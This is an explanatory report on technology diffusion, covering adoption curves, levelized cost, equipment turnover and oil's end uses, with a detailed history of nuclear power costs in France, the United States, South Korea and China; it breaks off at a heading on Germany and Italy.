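# Why ready technologies spread slowly: nuclear power, biomanufacturing and the replacement of petroleum, with lessons for AI

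## How the spread of a technology is measured, and what petroleum is used for

Petroleum supplies most of the fuel that moves people and goods, and most of the carbon in plastics and synthetic chemicals. Alternatives for much of this have existed for decades. A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which can drive a ship, a factory process or an electricity generator. Industrial microbes, the yeasts and bacteria that companies grow in large tanks, turn sugar into alcohols, acids and other carbon compounds, some of which can replace oil refinery products. Yet petroleum has kept most of its markets. To explain why, we first need to decide how to measure the spread of a technology, because the same technology can seem to spread quickly by one measure and slowly by another.

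### From invention to widespread use

An invention is a device or process that works. First commercial use comes when somebody sells it or earns money by running it. Diffusion is the spread of the technology among its possible users after it first works in practice.

Long gaps can separate these stages. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) describes the case of air conditioning in the United States. Willis Carrier built the first modern system in 1902. Cheap window units, which a household could install without rebuilding its heating, arrived only in 1947, and a quarter of Americans had air conditioning by 1963. Reaching that share took sixteen years counting from the window unit, or sixty-one counting from Carrier's system.

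An adoption lag is the time between a technology's first working use and its first use in a given country, industry or firm. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, measures the lag from invention instead. By that measure, according to WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the car took about 36 years to reach the average country, while people almost everywhere tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. A short lag shows only that somebody has started using a technology. Intensity of use measures how much adopters use it, and WIPO warns that a 50 percent adoption rate is little guide to economic impact if most of the adopting firms barely use the technology.

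A technology is technically ready once someone has shown it to work at or near commercial scale, whatever it costs. For example, chemists can make good motor fuel from sugar, from wood, or from hydrogen and carbon dioxide, but whether anyone buys it depends on the price of petrol. A technology may also need complementary investment, meaning other equipment, skills, rules or reorganization without which it does not pay. Cars needed roads, filling stations and repair shops. A drop-in product needs little of this because it works in existing equipment and supply chains without changes, which is why makers of alternative fuels try so hard to copy petrol, diesel and jet fuel molecule by molecule.

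### The logistic curve

Uptake often starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Zvi Griliches documented the pattern in 1957 for hybrid corn in the United States, and economists have since found it in many other products. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

F is the share of the final market that the technology has reached at time t, t0 is the moment at which that share is one half, and b sets the steepness. Dividing F by the share still to be won, 1 − F, gives a simpler expression:

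F / (1 − F) = exp(b(t − t0)), so t = t0 + (1/b) × ln(F / (1 − F))

The ratio F/(1 − F) is 1/9 at 10 percent and 9 at 90 percent. Going from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes (ln 9 − ln(1/9))/b, which is ln(81)/b, or about 4.39/b.

Suppose b is 0.3 per year and t0 is 2040. The technology reaches 10 percent in late 2032 and 90 percent in early 2047, 14.6 years later. Going from 1 percent to 99 percent takes about 31 years. In 2030 the technology's share is below 5 percent but growing by a third each year, so an observer could accurately describe it as negligible or as growing explosively.

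The curve is of limited use for forecasting because it describes adoption that has already happened. As WIPO points out, it does not explain why adoption starts slowly or where it stops. Some technologies spread in several waves, or stall. The main practical problem is the ceiling, because F is a share of the final market, which nobody knows in advance. For example, a fuel that eventually takes 20 percent of all sales has completed 90 percent of its curve when it reaches 18 percent.

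### How long energy transitions take

How quickly an energy source appears to spread depends heavily on the measure chosen, as a dispute among energy researchers shows. The established view, argued at length by the geographer Vaclav Smil, is that changes of energy source take many decades. Crude oil passed a quarter of world energy supply in 1953, about nine decades after Edwin Drake's first commercial well in Pennsylvania. *How long will it take?* (Sovacool, 2016) questions whether the evidence always supports this view. Sovacool's working paper on the history and politics of transitions gives ten quick cases and times each from 1 percent to 25 percent of its market, except Ontario's exit from coal, which is timed in reverse. Gas stoves in Indonesia took three years, nuclear electricity in France took eleven, and air conditioning in the United States took sixteen. Brazil's flex-fuel cars,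 which run on any mixture of petrol and ethanol, were the fastest, at one year.

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (2016), replied that these timings measured different things from the historical studies. They objected first that the timings ended at 25 percent, whereas historians of energy usually measure to 50 percent, and they doubled Sovacool's figures to compensate. That correction looks too large. On the logistic curve, which they use themselves, going from 1 to 25 percent takes ln(33)/b, or 3.5/b, where b is the growth rate. Going from 1 to 50 percent takes ln(99)/b, or 4.6/b, so the right factor is about 1.3. Even the doubled figures, 6 to 32 years, are well below the 47 to 69 years that they cite for western European transitions in the twentieth century, so the different endpoints explain only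 part of the gap.

Their second objection is more serious. Sovacool had counted Brazilian car sales, which are a flow, but the state of an energy system depends on the stock of equipment in use. Flex-fuel models made up 90 percent of new cars sold in 2009 but only 40 percent of registered cars in 2010. Because their owners could still buy petrol, ethanol's share of fuel was even lower, at 18 percent of the energy used in Brazilian road transport. All three percentages are correct, but the last is the one that measures how much petroleum Brazil had replaced.

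A technology's share can also mislead because the denominator may be growing, so a technology can expand quickly without displacing anything. Sovacool gives the example of American hydroelectric capacity, which tripled between 1949 and 1964. Hydropower's share nevertheless fell from 32 to 16 percent, because demand for electricity and output from other sources grew faster.

Grubler and colleagues also noted that timing a technology's spread from 1 percent leaves out the earlier years of trial and redesign, which averaged 22 in one sample of 16 energy technologies. Countries that adopt late skip much of this work because others have already done it, and several of Sovacool's cases were late adopters, small markets or both. Many were also simple substitutions of one technology for another. American railways replaced steam locomotives in about 12 years on existing tracks, whereas the rail network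 had taken 54 years to build.

Sovacool had already conceded much of this, writing that apparent speed often depends on "what or when one counts". In that paper, the Brazilian transition took one year, more than twenty, almost thirty or more than eighty, depending on the starting event. In a later reply to critics, *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, Sovacool and Geels asked analysts to consider speed separately for different parts and scales of the energy system. The quick cases are real, and they show what a government or a good product can do in one market. But Grubler and colleagues have the better measure for the replacement of petroleum, because oil use depends on the whole stock of engines, boilers and chemical plants.

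Even total energy can be measured in more than one way. A petrol engine loses most of its fuel's energy as heat, while an electric motor loses little, so a unit of electricity in a car replaces several units of petrol. Fuel consumption statistics therefore understate how much driving has become electric. Measuring useful energy, the part that ends up as motion, warmth or light, avoids this problem. In *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), the energy body of the industrialized countries, gave this measure a central place for the first time in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

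### What a new plant must earn

Levelized cost is the average price per unit of output that repays a plant's construction, financing, fuel and upkeep over its life. Money that arrives later is worth less to an investor, so the formula discounts both costs and output:

levelized cost = Σ [(I_t + M_t + F_t) / (1 + r)^t] / Σ [Q_t / (1 + r)^t]

In year t, I_t is spending on construction, M_t on upkeep, and F_t on fuel and raw material. Q_t is output in that year, and r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require.

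A hypothetical fuel plant costs $1 billion to build, makes 200 million litres a year for 20 years, and spends 40 cents a litre on raw material, labour and upkeep. At a required return of 8 percent, it must also pay its financiers about $102 million a year, or 51 cents a litre. The levelized cost is the sum, 91 cents a litre. The incumbent, the established technology that the plant has to displace, is an old, debt-free refinery that makes a litre for 60 cents.

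The running cost is the cost of making one more unit at an existing plant. It is 40 cents for the new plant and 60 cents for the refinery, but the refinery can still undersell the new plant. Its owner has already spent the construction money and cannot recover it by closing, so the owner has reason to keep operating at any price above 60 cents. Nobody will build the new plant unless they expect a price of at least 91 cents. Cheaper finance narrows the gap, but even at a 4 percent return the new plant's levelized cost is 77 cents, which is still above the refinery's running cost.

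The result changes when the refinery wears out or demand outgrows it. If building a replacement refinery added 35 cents a litre, its fuel would have to sell for 95 cents, and the new process would be cheaper. New technologies therefore tend to get their first large orders where markets are growing or old equipment is due for retirement. The price of the established product can also change. Oil prices fell by 15 percent on average in 2025 because supply was plentiful, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). An investor who had planned a rival plant around 2024 prices would have earned less than expected, even if the technology worked as planned.

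New processes do get cheaper with practice. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If the first unit costs C1 and the x-th unit costs C(x), then

C(x) = C1 × x^(−a), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−a)

With a learning rate of 20 percent (a = 0.32), if the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. The total cost reduction depends on the number of doublings, which favours small products. A factory making millions of identical units goes through twenty doublings, while a country that builds fifty large power stations goes through fewer than six. At a 5 percent learning rate, the fiftieth station would be only a quarter cheaper than the first. The learning rate is a summary of past data, not a law of nature, and costs sometimes rise with experience.

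Somebody has to buy the expensive early units, but every firm in an industry has a reason to let another firm order first. A first-of-a-kind plant, the first of its design built at commercial scale, carries costs and risks that later copies should not.

### How long old equipment stays

Even if every new car were electric, petrol and diesel cars would stay on the road for years. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), just over 20 million electric cars were sold in 2025, about a quarter of all new cars, so the world buys roughly 80 million cars a year. Suppose that all new cars were electric from today, that the total number of cars stayed constant, and that each car lasted 16 years. The fleet would then be 80 million times 16, or 1.28 billion cars. Ignoring the electric cars already in the fleet, petrol and diesel cars would disappear at 80 million a year, so half would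 remain after 8 years and none after 16.

Owners scrap cars at different ages. If they scrapped one-sixteenth of the remaining petrol cars each year, half would be left after 11 years and a tenth after 37. The actual decline would fall between this pattern and one in which every car is scrapped at the same age, with some old cars lasting much longer than the rest, often after being exported to poorer countries. Petrol consumption would fall faster than the number of petrol cars, because people drive old cars less.

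When American rules required catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, practically all new cars had them within a year. But Grubler and colleagues report that the devices took 10 years to reach 80 percent of cars in use and 20 years to reach 98 percent. Buyers had no choice and infrastructure was not an obstacle, so this was close to the fastest that a fleet could change without scrapping cars early.

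In an ordinary market, sales shift to a new technology gradually, and the time it takes to replace existing equipment adds to the delay. If the electric share of car sales follows a logistic curve and cars last 16 years, half the fleet is electric 8 years after half of sales are. Ships, refineries and chemical plants last longer than cars, so the same calculation gives a longer lag for them.

### Where the oil goes

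World oil demand in 2025 was about 105 million barrels a day (a barrel is 159 litres). OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, gives 105.1 million, according to S&P Global's *OPEC hikes 2050 oil demand forecast again* (2026). The International Energy Agency forecast in November 2026 that demand would fall by 2.7 million barrels a day that year, to 102.3 million, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *МЭА понизило прогноз спроса на нефть в 2026 году* (2026). That implies 105.0 million in 2025.

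The fall in demand is due more to war than to replacement. In January the IEA still expected a record year, according to EnergyComment's *Global Oil Demand 2026 and Transport Fuels (January Update)* (2026). The US and Israeli war with Iran then cut exports from the Gulf, and demand in the second quarter was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports the IEA's view that high prices, electrification and more efficient vehicles are also slowing the recovery in demand for road fuel. Data from 2025 therefore give a better picture of how oil is normally used.

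Road vehicles use the most petroleum, a little over two-fifths of the total by a common rule of thumb, or some 45 million barrels a day. An unofficial summary of *IEA World Energy Outlook 2025 (WEO-2025)* gives 7 million barrels a day for aviation and 5 million for shipping in 2024. Petrochemical plants also use petroleum as feedstock, the raw material they turn into products rather than burn for heat. This feedstock is mainly naphtha, ethane and liquefied petroleum gas. According to the IEA's review, feedstock use rose 1.2 percent worldwide in 2025, with China adding about 200,000 barrels a day and the advanced economies adding nothing. If China accounted for most of the increase, total feedstock use would be around 17 million barrels a day, give or take a few million.

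That leaves about 30 million barrels a day. The largest use is heat for buildings, cooking and factories. The rest goes to farm and construction machinery, road tar, lubricants, refineries' own needs and power stations, which use perhaps 4 million.

| Use of oil | Million barrels a day, rounded | What a reactor could supply | What microbes could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road transport | 45 | Electricity for electric vehicles | Ethanol to mix with petrol |
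| Aviation | 7 | Nothing directly | Alcohols that a chemical plant can convert to jet fuel |
| Shipping | 5 | Propulsion, from a reactor on board | Alcohol fuels, for engines built to burn them |
| Chemical feedstock | 17 | Process heat, but no carbon | Some chemicals and plastics, or their ingredients |
| Electricity | 4 | Electricity | Very little |
| Heat and all other uses | 26 | Heat, near the reactor or through electricity | Very little |

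The small figure for electricity limits how much petroleum nuclear power can replace directly. Oil once fuelled many power stations. Denmark made 90 percent of its electricity from oil in 1976, but five years later, Sovacool notes, coal supplied 95 percent. Where utilities have switched away from oil, a new reactor on the grid displaces coal or gas. It displaces petroleum only if cars, furnaces or ships run on its electricity or heat, which requires complementary investment.

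Microbes, by contrast, make molecules, so their natural targets are liquid fuels and feedstock. They need sugar or some other source of carbon and energy. Ethanol blends into petrol, but most cars accept only a limited proportion. Microbes are in principle better suited to making chemicals, because the products must contain carbon, which clean electricity cannot replace. They also face less competition there. The IEA attributes the continued rise in China's feedstock demand partly to a lack of substitutes, while its demand for road fuel has stopped growing as drivers switch to electric vehicles.

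Forecasters disagree about whether road transport will use more oil, but they expect petrochemicals and aviation to use more. The *IEA World Energy Outlook 2025 (WEO-2025)* summary shows passenger cars using 2.6 million barrels a day less by 2035 under governments' stated policies, while petrochemical feedstock use rises by 3.3 million and aviation use by 2.2 million. OPEC expects all three sectors to grow by 2050, Argus Media reports, with road transport using 5.7 million barrels a day more, petrochemicals 4.6 million more and aviation 4.2 million more.

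Aviation is the use of petroleum that neither nuclear power nor biomanufacturing serves directly. An airliner cannot carry a shielded reactor, and the alcohols that microbes make most cheaply hold too little energy per kilogram for long flights. Reactors could instead make hydrogen for synthetic kerosene, and microbes could make alcohol for refiners to convert into jet fuel. Each route requires an additional plant with its own levelized cost.

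## Nuclear electricity in France and the United States

In 1973, nuclear reactors could replace petroleum more easily in power stations than in any of its other markets. A reactor is nearly a drop-in replacement for an oil-fired boiler, because customers use the same electricity through the same wires. In October of that year, Arab oil producers cut exports, the price of crude roughly quadrupled within months, and utilities in many rich countries looked for another fuel.

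France and the United States make a good comparison because they built much the same kind of reactor. In a pressurized-water reactor, pumps push water through the core at a pressure too high for it to boil, and this water heats a second circuit whose steam drives a turbine. Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, developed the version that French factories later made under licence. France completed 58 of these reactors and came to rely on them for most of its electricity. American utilities cancelled nearly as many reactors as they finished, and the cost of those they finished rose steeply.

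### The Messmer plan

France had prepared much of its nuclear program before the oil shock. Through the 1960s its atomic energy commission, the CEA, promoted a French gas-cooled design, while the state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), wanted larger American reactors. EDF won in 1970 and ordered six pressurized-water reactors over the next three years (Grubler, 2009, *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*). Meanwhile, a committee of officials and engineers known as PEON drew up plans for a much larger expansion.

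After the shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer made those plans national policy. The government would order 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years (a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large unit). Jeffrey Heninger notes in the AI Impacts case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) that Messmer announced this without a public or parliamentary debate. EDF had at first also ordered boiling-water reactors from a rival supplier to keep some competition, but in 1975 and 1976 it dropped them and settled on the Westinghouse type alone. A series of mergers left Framatome as the main company for reactors, Alsthom for turbines and COGEMA for fuel.

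EDF ordered reactors in batches, called series, and kept the design fixed within each one. It also managed construction itself, with thousands of its own engineers. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the utility, recalled that a good idea for an improvement was saved for the next series, "but right now, we change nothing". The table gives Grubler's figures for each series.

| Series | Reactors | Construction period | Average construction time, months |
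|---|---|---|---|
| 900 megawatts, Westinghouse licence | 34 | 1971–1987 | 63 to 67 |
| 1,300 megawatts, Westinghouse licence | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 |
| 1,300 megawatts, partly French redesign | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 |
| 1,500 megawatts, new French design | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 |

Reactors across the whole French programme took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 months for a large sample of American reactors. Three-quarters of the French capacity joined the grid between 1980 and 1990, and the completed fleet generated close to 80 percent of France's electricity.

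State ownership let EDF borrow on favourable terms, and by the early 1980s its debt was nearly twice its annual turnover. Opponents of the nuclear programme had few ways to influence it. Protests grew between 1975 and 1977 and faded after some turned violent. Graduates of a few elite engineering schools held the senior posts in the ministry, the CEA and EDF, and the safety regulator was not independent of them. François Mitterrand campaigned for president in 1981 on a pause in reactor orders and a referendum. After the election, parliament debated the programme for two days, and it continued with fewer orders.

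The planners badly overestimated demand. In 1973 PEON expected France to need 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but actual demand was 430. EDF therefore exported about a fifth of its nuclear output, ran many reactors below full power, and promoted electric heating so successfully that two-thirds of new homes had it. A private company might not have survived an error of that size. Because EDF had a monopoly and state backing, its customers and the treasury paid for the mistake and construction continued.

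### How much oil the reactors replaced

Oil supplied roughly 40 percent of French electricity in 1973 and about 2 percent by the late 1980s. In the United States, its share fell from about 17 percent in 1973 to about 4 percent in 1985. Reactors replaced most of the oil in France, but in the United States coal replaced more of it than reactors did. Between 1978 and 1985, when American oil-fired generation fell fastest, output from coal plants grew about four times as much as output from reactors.

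Eliminating oil from French power stations could have cut the country's 1973 oil consumption by only about one-seventh. France generated about 180 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, 40 percent of it from oil. An oil-fired station turns a little over a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, so this took around 17 million tonnes of oil, out of more than 120 million tonnes used nationally. The same rough calculation for the United States gives about a tenth.

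The rest of the oil went to vehicles, furnaces and chemical plants. Electric heating displaced some heating oil in France, but Grubler points out that the country still used 1.5 tonnes of oil per person in 2007, compared with 1.3 in Italy, which had no working reactors, and 1.3 in the European Union as a whole. The comparison is loose because Italy burned more natural gas and imported French nuclear power. But France's oil use remained high even after it had replaced nearly all the oil in its power stations, because people still drove, flew and bought plastics.

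### American orders, cancellations and Three Mile Island

The United States had no counterpart to EDF. Dozens of utilities ordered reactors, and each chose its own supplier, engineering firm and site. At first the results were good. Palladium's magazine essay *How America Lost the Atomic Age* reports that manufacturers sold early plants at fixed prices to create a market, and that by the late 1960s the cheaper reactors cost about $1,000 per kilowatt and took three to five years to build. The essay blames regulation and activists for the worse results that followed.

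Local opponents had already stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s. In 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which gave opponents a stronger basis for lawsuits. Two years later a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to assess each plant's environmental effects even if no one had objected. The commission suspended licensing while it rewrote its procedures. It had both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power.

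The oil shock made oil-fired electricity expensive, but it also brought inflation, high interest rates and an end to the rapid growth in electricity demand on which utilities had based their reactor orders. By 1978 new orders had nearly stopped. Reactors that came into service just before 1979 cost about $2,500 per kilowatt.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came after all this, in March 1979. A valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half the core of one reactor melted. Little radiation escaped, and nobody outside the plant received more than a millisievert, less than a year's natural background dose. But the NRC then demanded far more documentation and testing, and utilities with half-built plants had to redo finished work. By Heninger's figures, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as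 those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

Utilities eventually cancelled more than a hundred reactors, including the nearly finished Midland plant in Michigan, which was also meant to supply steam to a chemical works. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, note that 40 percent of the cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident. The industry had already lost most of its customers when the accident made matters worse.

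Interest made up much of the cost of projects that continued. It rose from about 35 percent of total cost for plants begun in the mid-1960s to about 65 percent for those begun a decade later, according to Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. Even without interest, plants begun after 1970 cost on average 241 percent more than their owners had estimated.

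### Vogtle 3 and 4

The reactors that Georgia Power and its partners added to the Vogtle plant were the first started in the United States after the 1970s to be finished. The owners chose the AP1000, a new Westinghouse design whose emergency cooling relies on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps. According to the American Nuclear Society's magazine, Georgia Power applied to the state regulator in August 2008, won approval in March 2009 and received federal licences in February 2012. Each licence covered construction and operation, so the owners did not face a separate licensing contest after construction.

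| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 in service | April 2016 | July 2023 |
| Unit 4 in service | April 2017 | April 2024 |
| Total cost | $14 billion | nearly $35 billion |
| Cost per kilowatt | about $6,400 | about $15,800 |

The planned dates come from staff testimony to the Georgia Public Service Commission. The Associated Press calculated the final cost, given in WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*, by adding the owners' $31 billion to the $3.7 billion that Westinghouse, the original contractor, paid to leave the project. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017. That same year, the owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina, the only comparable American project, abandoned it after spending $9 billion.

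Georgia Power's customers began paying for the reactors well before they produced any power. Axios' *Plant Vogtle nuclear reactor starts commercial operations* (2024) reports that a 2009 state law let the company charge customers about $1.6 billion in advance for financing costs. In December 2023 the state commission let the company recover $7.56 billion through its rates. Georgia Power had expected to spend more than $10 billion by completion, according to S&P Global (2024), so its shareholders bore part of the loss.

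Supporters of nuclear power see a more hopeful lesson in the second unit. In the opinion article *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, Jamison (2026) writes that experience from Unit 3 made Unit 4 dramatically cheaper, but gives no figures. If that is right, the next American customer could benefit from the crews' experience, but only by ordering soon enough to hire them.

### How construction cost, delay and interest set the price

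The levelized cost formula shows why these projects were so sensitive to trouble. Take a hypothetical reactor that costs $5,000 per kilowatt to build before interest, a figure that the industry calls the overnight cost, as if the builders had finished in one night. The owner spends the money in equal amounts at the end of each year for six years, and requires a return of 6 percent. With interest, each kilowatt has cost $5,813 by the day the plant opens:

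5,000 × (1.06⁶ − 1) / (0.06 × 6) = 5,813

Repaying this over 40 years takes $386 a year. A kilowatt of capacity that runs 90 percent of the time produces 7.9 megawatt-hours a year, so construction adds $49 to the price of each megawatt-hour. If fuel, staff and upkeep add another $25, the total is $74.

| Case | Overnight cost per kilowatt | Years to build | Required return | Price per megawatt-hour |
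|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $5,000 | 6 | 6% | $74 |
| Cheap state finance | $5,000 | 6 | 3% | $55 |
| Longer construction | $5,000 | 12 | 6% | $84 |
| Costlier finance | $5,000 | 6 | 10% | $108 |
| Construction cost doubles | $10,000 | 6 | 6% | $123 |
| All three problems | $10,000 | 12 | 10% | $256 |

Six extra years add only $10 at a 6 percent return but $32 at 10 percent. The table also understates the cost of delay because it assumes spending slows to match the schedule. On a real site, the owner has often spent most of the money before work stalls, and crews and supervisors stay on the payroll.

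Under the base-case assumptions, and assuming Vogtle's totals include interest, its electricity would cost about $79 per megawatt-hour as planned and about $158 as built. Customers will not see their bills double, because regulators average Vogtle's cost with that of older power stations. But another utility deciding whether to build a reactor would have to take the higher figure seriously.

Borrowing costs also matter when comparing countries. A state-owned company that borrows at 3 percent can sell power for about half the price that a private company borrowing at 10 percent must charge, even if both build the same reactor equally well.

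### What drove up American construction costs

Eash-Gates and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of the American cost increase. They first collected overnight costs for 107 reactors and estimated a learning rate of minus 115 percent, meaning that the cost per kilowatt slightly more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. To check whether a mixture of designs had hidden some improvement, they separated out the four standard designs with the most capacity. Costs rose for all four, and the first plant was the cheapest in three. Plants of the same nominal design still differed from site to site, so they were not true copies in the French sense.

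The researchers then used a government database to divide the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 categories, and compared 1976 with 1987. The reactor had stayed the same, but the plant had become much more expensive to build. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision, scheduling and temporary buildings caused 72 percent of the increase.

To find out why, they studied one structure closely. The containment building is the thick steel and concrete shell that would hold in radioactive material after an accident. They modelled its construction cost per watt of plant capacity as a sum over its materials:

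cost = Σ (V / Q) × (f × p + w / v)

V is the volume of the structure, and Q is the plant's electrical output. For each material, f is its share of the volume, p is its price, w is the hourly wage, and v is the volume that one worker installs in an hour. If v halves, the labour cost of each cubic metre doubles. Between 1976 and 1987 the design did not change, but v fell by about 40 percent for steel and 50 percent for concrete. Productivity also fell in American construction as a whole, but five or six times more slowly. After 1987 the main cause of rising costs was the AP1000 design, which needs a free-standing steel shell five times as thick as before.

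The researchers attributed about 30 percent of the containment building's extra cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety inspection and related procedures that interfered with work on site. This is the best available measure of the direct effect of regulation, but it probably understates the total effect. They counted some slowdowns caused by new quality standards under research and development, along with the redesign, which was partly for safety. They put low morale in another category, although regulation may have contributed to it. However, the containment is the largest safety structure in the plant, and regulators presumably had less influence on the cost of the turbine hall. The containment's direct construction cost was also only 3 to 4 percent of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987, so applying the 30 percent figure to a whole reactor requires caution.

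### Regulation or management?

In the book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, which the writer Jason Crawford reviewed in 2021, the engineer Jack Devanney argues that regulation was the main cause and that its effects go well beyond the cost of inspections. Regulators assume that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion, so they require plants to keep doses as low as "reasonably achievable". But what counts as reasonable depends partly on what a plant can afford, so a cheaper reactor lets the regulator require more protection until the saving is gone. The NRC is also blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity. Devanney estimates that nuclear power could cost $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour under better rules, compared with $70 to $120 in practice.

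Heninger draws on both writers and puts most weight on changes to the rules during construction. Heninger calculates that moving 20 percent of American electricity from coal to reactors with much lower costs would save customers about $16 billion a year and prevent thousands or tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Heninger assumes that American builders could match South Korean costs, about a quarter of their own, just by working under different rules. By the same figures, nuclear power would then cost about as much as power from natural gas, so customers would save money only where it replaced coal.

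The timing fits this argument better than critics sometimes allow. Costs were rising before Three Mile Island, but so was the number of rules, as the Calvert Cliffs ruling and the quality standards of the 1970s show. In 1988 the people who maintained the government database that Eash-Gates and colleagues used blamed the growth in indirect costs largely on new regulations and the industry's reaction to them. They described constant design changes to meet new requirements, and crews tearing out and redoing work.

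Yet some utilities coped far better than others under the same federal rules. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was under construction at the time of the accident, but its owner still finished it in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute's research summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Surveys of workers at other plants of the period found that they could do no useful work for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor planning on site. Missing tools and materials accounted for 27 percent of the lost time, and workers also had to wait for other trades to clear the area.

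Contracts made this worse because many utilities paid engineering firms their costs plus a fee, which gave the firms little reason to save money. Grubler cites a 1996 statistical study by McCabe, who found that American builders learned less from experience when the utility and the construction firm were more widely separated. EDF avoided that problem by managing its own sites, but the Vogtle project did not avoid it. Crews there and at V.C. Summer placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, even with large prefabricated sections meant to speed up the work.

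Weak demand explains the cancellations better than regulation does. A utility whose sales have stopped growing does not need another power station at any likely price, and the wave of cancellations began while the rules were still much looser than they became after 1979. Regulation was probably the largest single cause of rising costs between 1971 and the late 1980s at the plants that utilities did finish, because it added work and caused delays when interest rates were high. Costs varied widely between plants, which shows that competent managers could have avoided much of the increase. Looser rules alone would not have rescued Vogtle. Congress and successive administrations have pushed for faster licensing since 2024, which should help with the part of the problem that regulators control.

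### Reactor costs in France, South Korea and China

France is a partial test of the regulatory explanation. Its rules were stable and its regulator rarely opposed the builders, but costs still rose. No public records gave the cost of each reactor, so Grubler estimated it from yearly spending on the whole programme. He assumed that spending on each reactor rose to a peak and then fell between its start and finish dates, and he divided each year's total accordingly. In 1998 francs, the estimated cost per kilowatt was about 4,200 in 1974, 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the last four reactors. The last reactors were about 3.5 times as expensive as the first, and the ratio stayed between 3 and 4.2 under different assumptions.

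He attributes most of this to choices within the industry. EDF wanted larger units, manufacturers wanted more French components, and the CEA wanted a wholly French design to replace the existing one, which worked. He considers safety improvements a minor factor. After 1981 the government also spread the few remaining orders over more years to preserve jobs and skills, which lengthened construction.

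France's national audit office published more detailed costs in 2012. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used them to conclude that earlier studies had overstated the rise, and that EDF learned when it repeated one size and type of reactor. Koomey and colleagues, who include Grubler, object that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering and other charges and cut EDF's figure for interest from €23 billion to €13 billion. Those omissions make every reactor look cheaper, but they understate the rise only if later reactors had a disproportionate share of the missing costs. Later reactors probably did have a larger share of the interest, because they took longer to build. French costs seem to have at least doubled, and may have more than tripled, mostly when EDF changed designs.

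American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, according to *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). If larger and more complicated designs raised costs as much in the United States as in France, then American regulators, courts and contractors multiplied them by a further three to five times. This estimate is rough because the countries started from different positions and the French estimates differ in how they treat interest.

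Researchers also disagree about whether nuclear power's costs must keep rising. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. It found that costs rose much less outside the United States and fell continuously in South Korea, and concluded that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend". South Korea had started with large, proven foreign reactors, and a single utility owned the whole fleet.

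Koomey and colleagues replied that overnight costs leave out the cost of delay, one of the main risks of building a reactor. They also noted that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern period, and that its figures came from the utility without an independent audit. They complained that Lovering's group had not released its data, which the Breakthrough Institute now offers for download. Their point about Korea still stands, and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts in Korean reactors is another reason to treat the country's figures with caution. Both groups agree that costs depend heavily on a country's institutions. If so, the American record is a poor guide to costs in a country that organizes construction differently.

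China now provides a larger example. Liu and colleagues found that its reactor construction costs halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level, while builders typically finished a reactor in five to six years. In a Harvard seminar, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu said they gathered total investment figures from news reports, yearbooks and environmental filings, then removed interest at an assumed 3.5 percent, close to what Chinese state companies pay. No outside auditor has checked these figures either.

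Liu attributes lower construction costs mainly to local supply chains. Plants with a larger share of Chinese equipment and labour cost less, and some Chinese components sell for half the price of imports. Repetition seemed to matter less. One domestic design showed no statistically significant learning. Another showed some, but it was mixed with the effects of local supply and of building several units on one site. The correlation between local content and lower costs is strong, but it does not prove that local supply lowered costs, because Chinese builders gained experience during the same years. New designs caused problems even in China. The Taishan plant, which uses a French design, cost about 70 percent more than its original budget.

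Other countries can copy some of China's practices, such as steady orders and stable rules. The United States is unlikely to copy its low construction wages or direct state financing, as the Breakthrough Institute's *What Can the U.S. Learn from Chinese Nuclear Deployment?* acknowledges. Chinese reactors do little to displace petroleum directly, since China makes almost no electricity from oil.

### Germany and Italy

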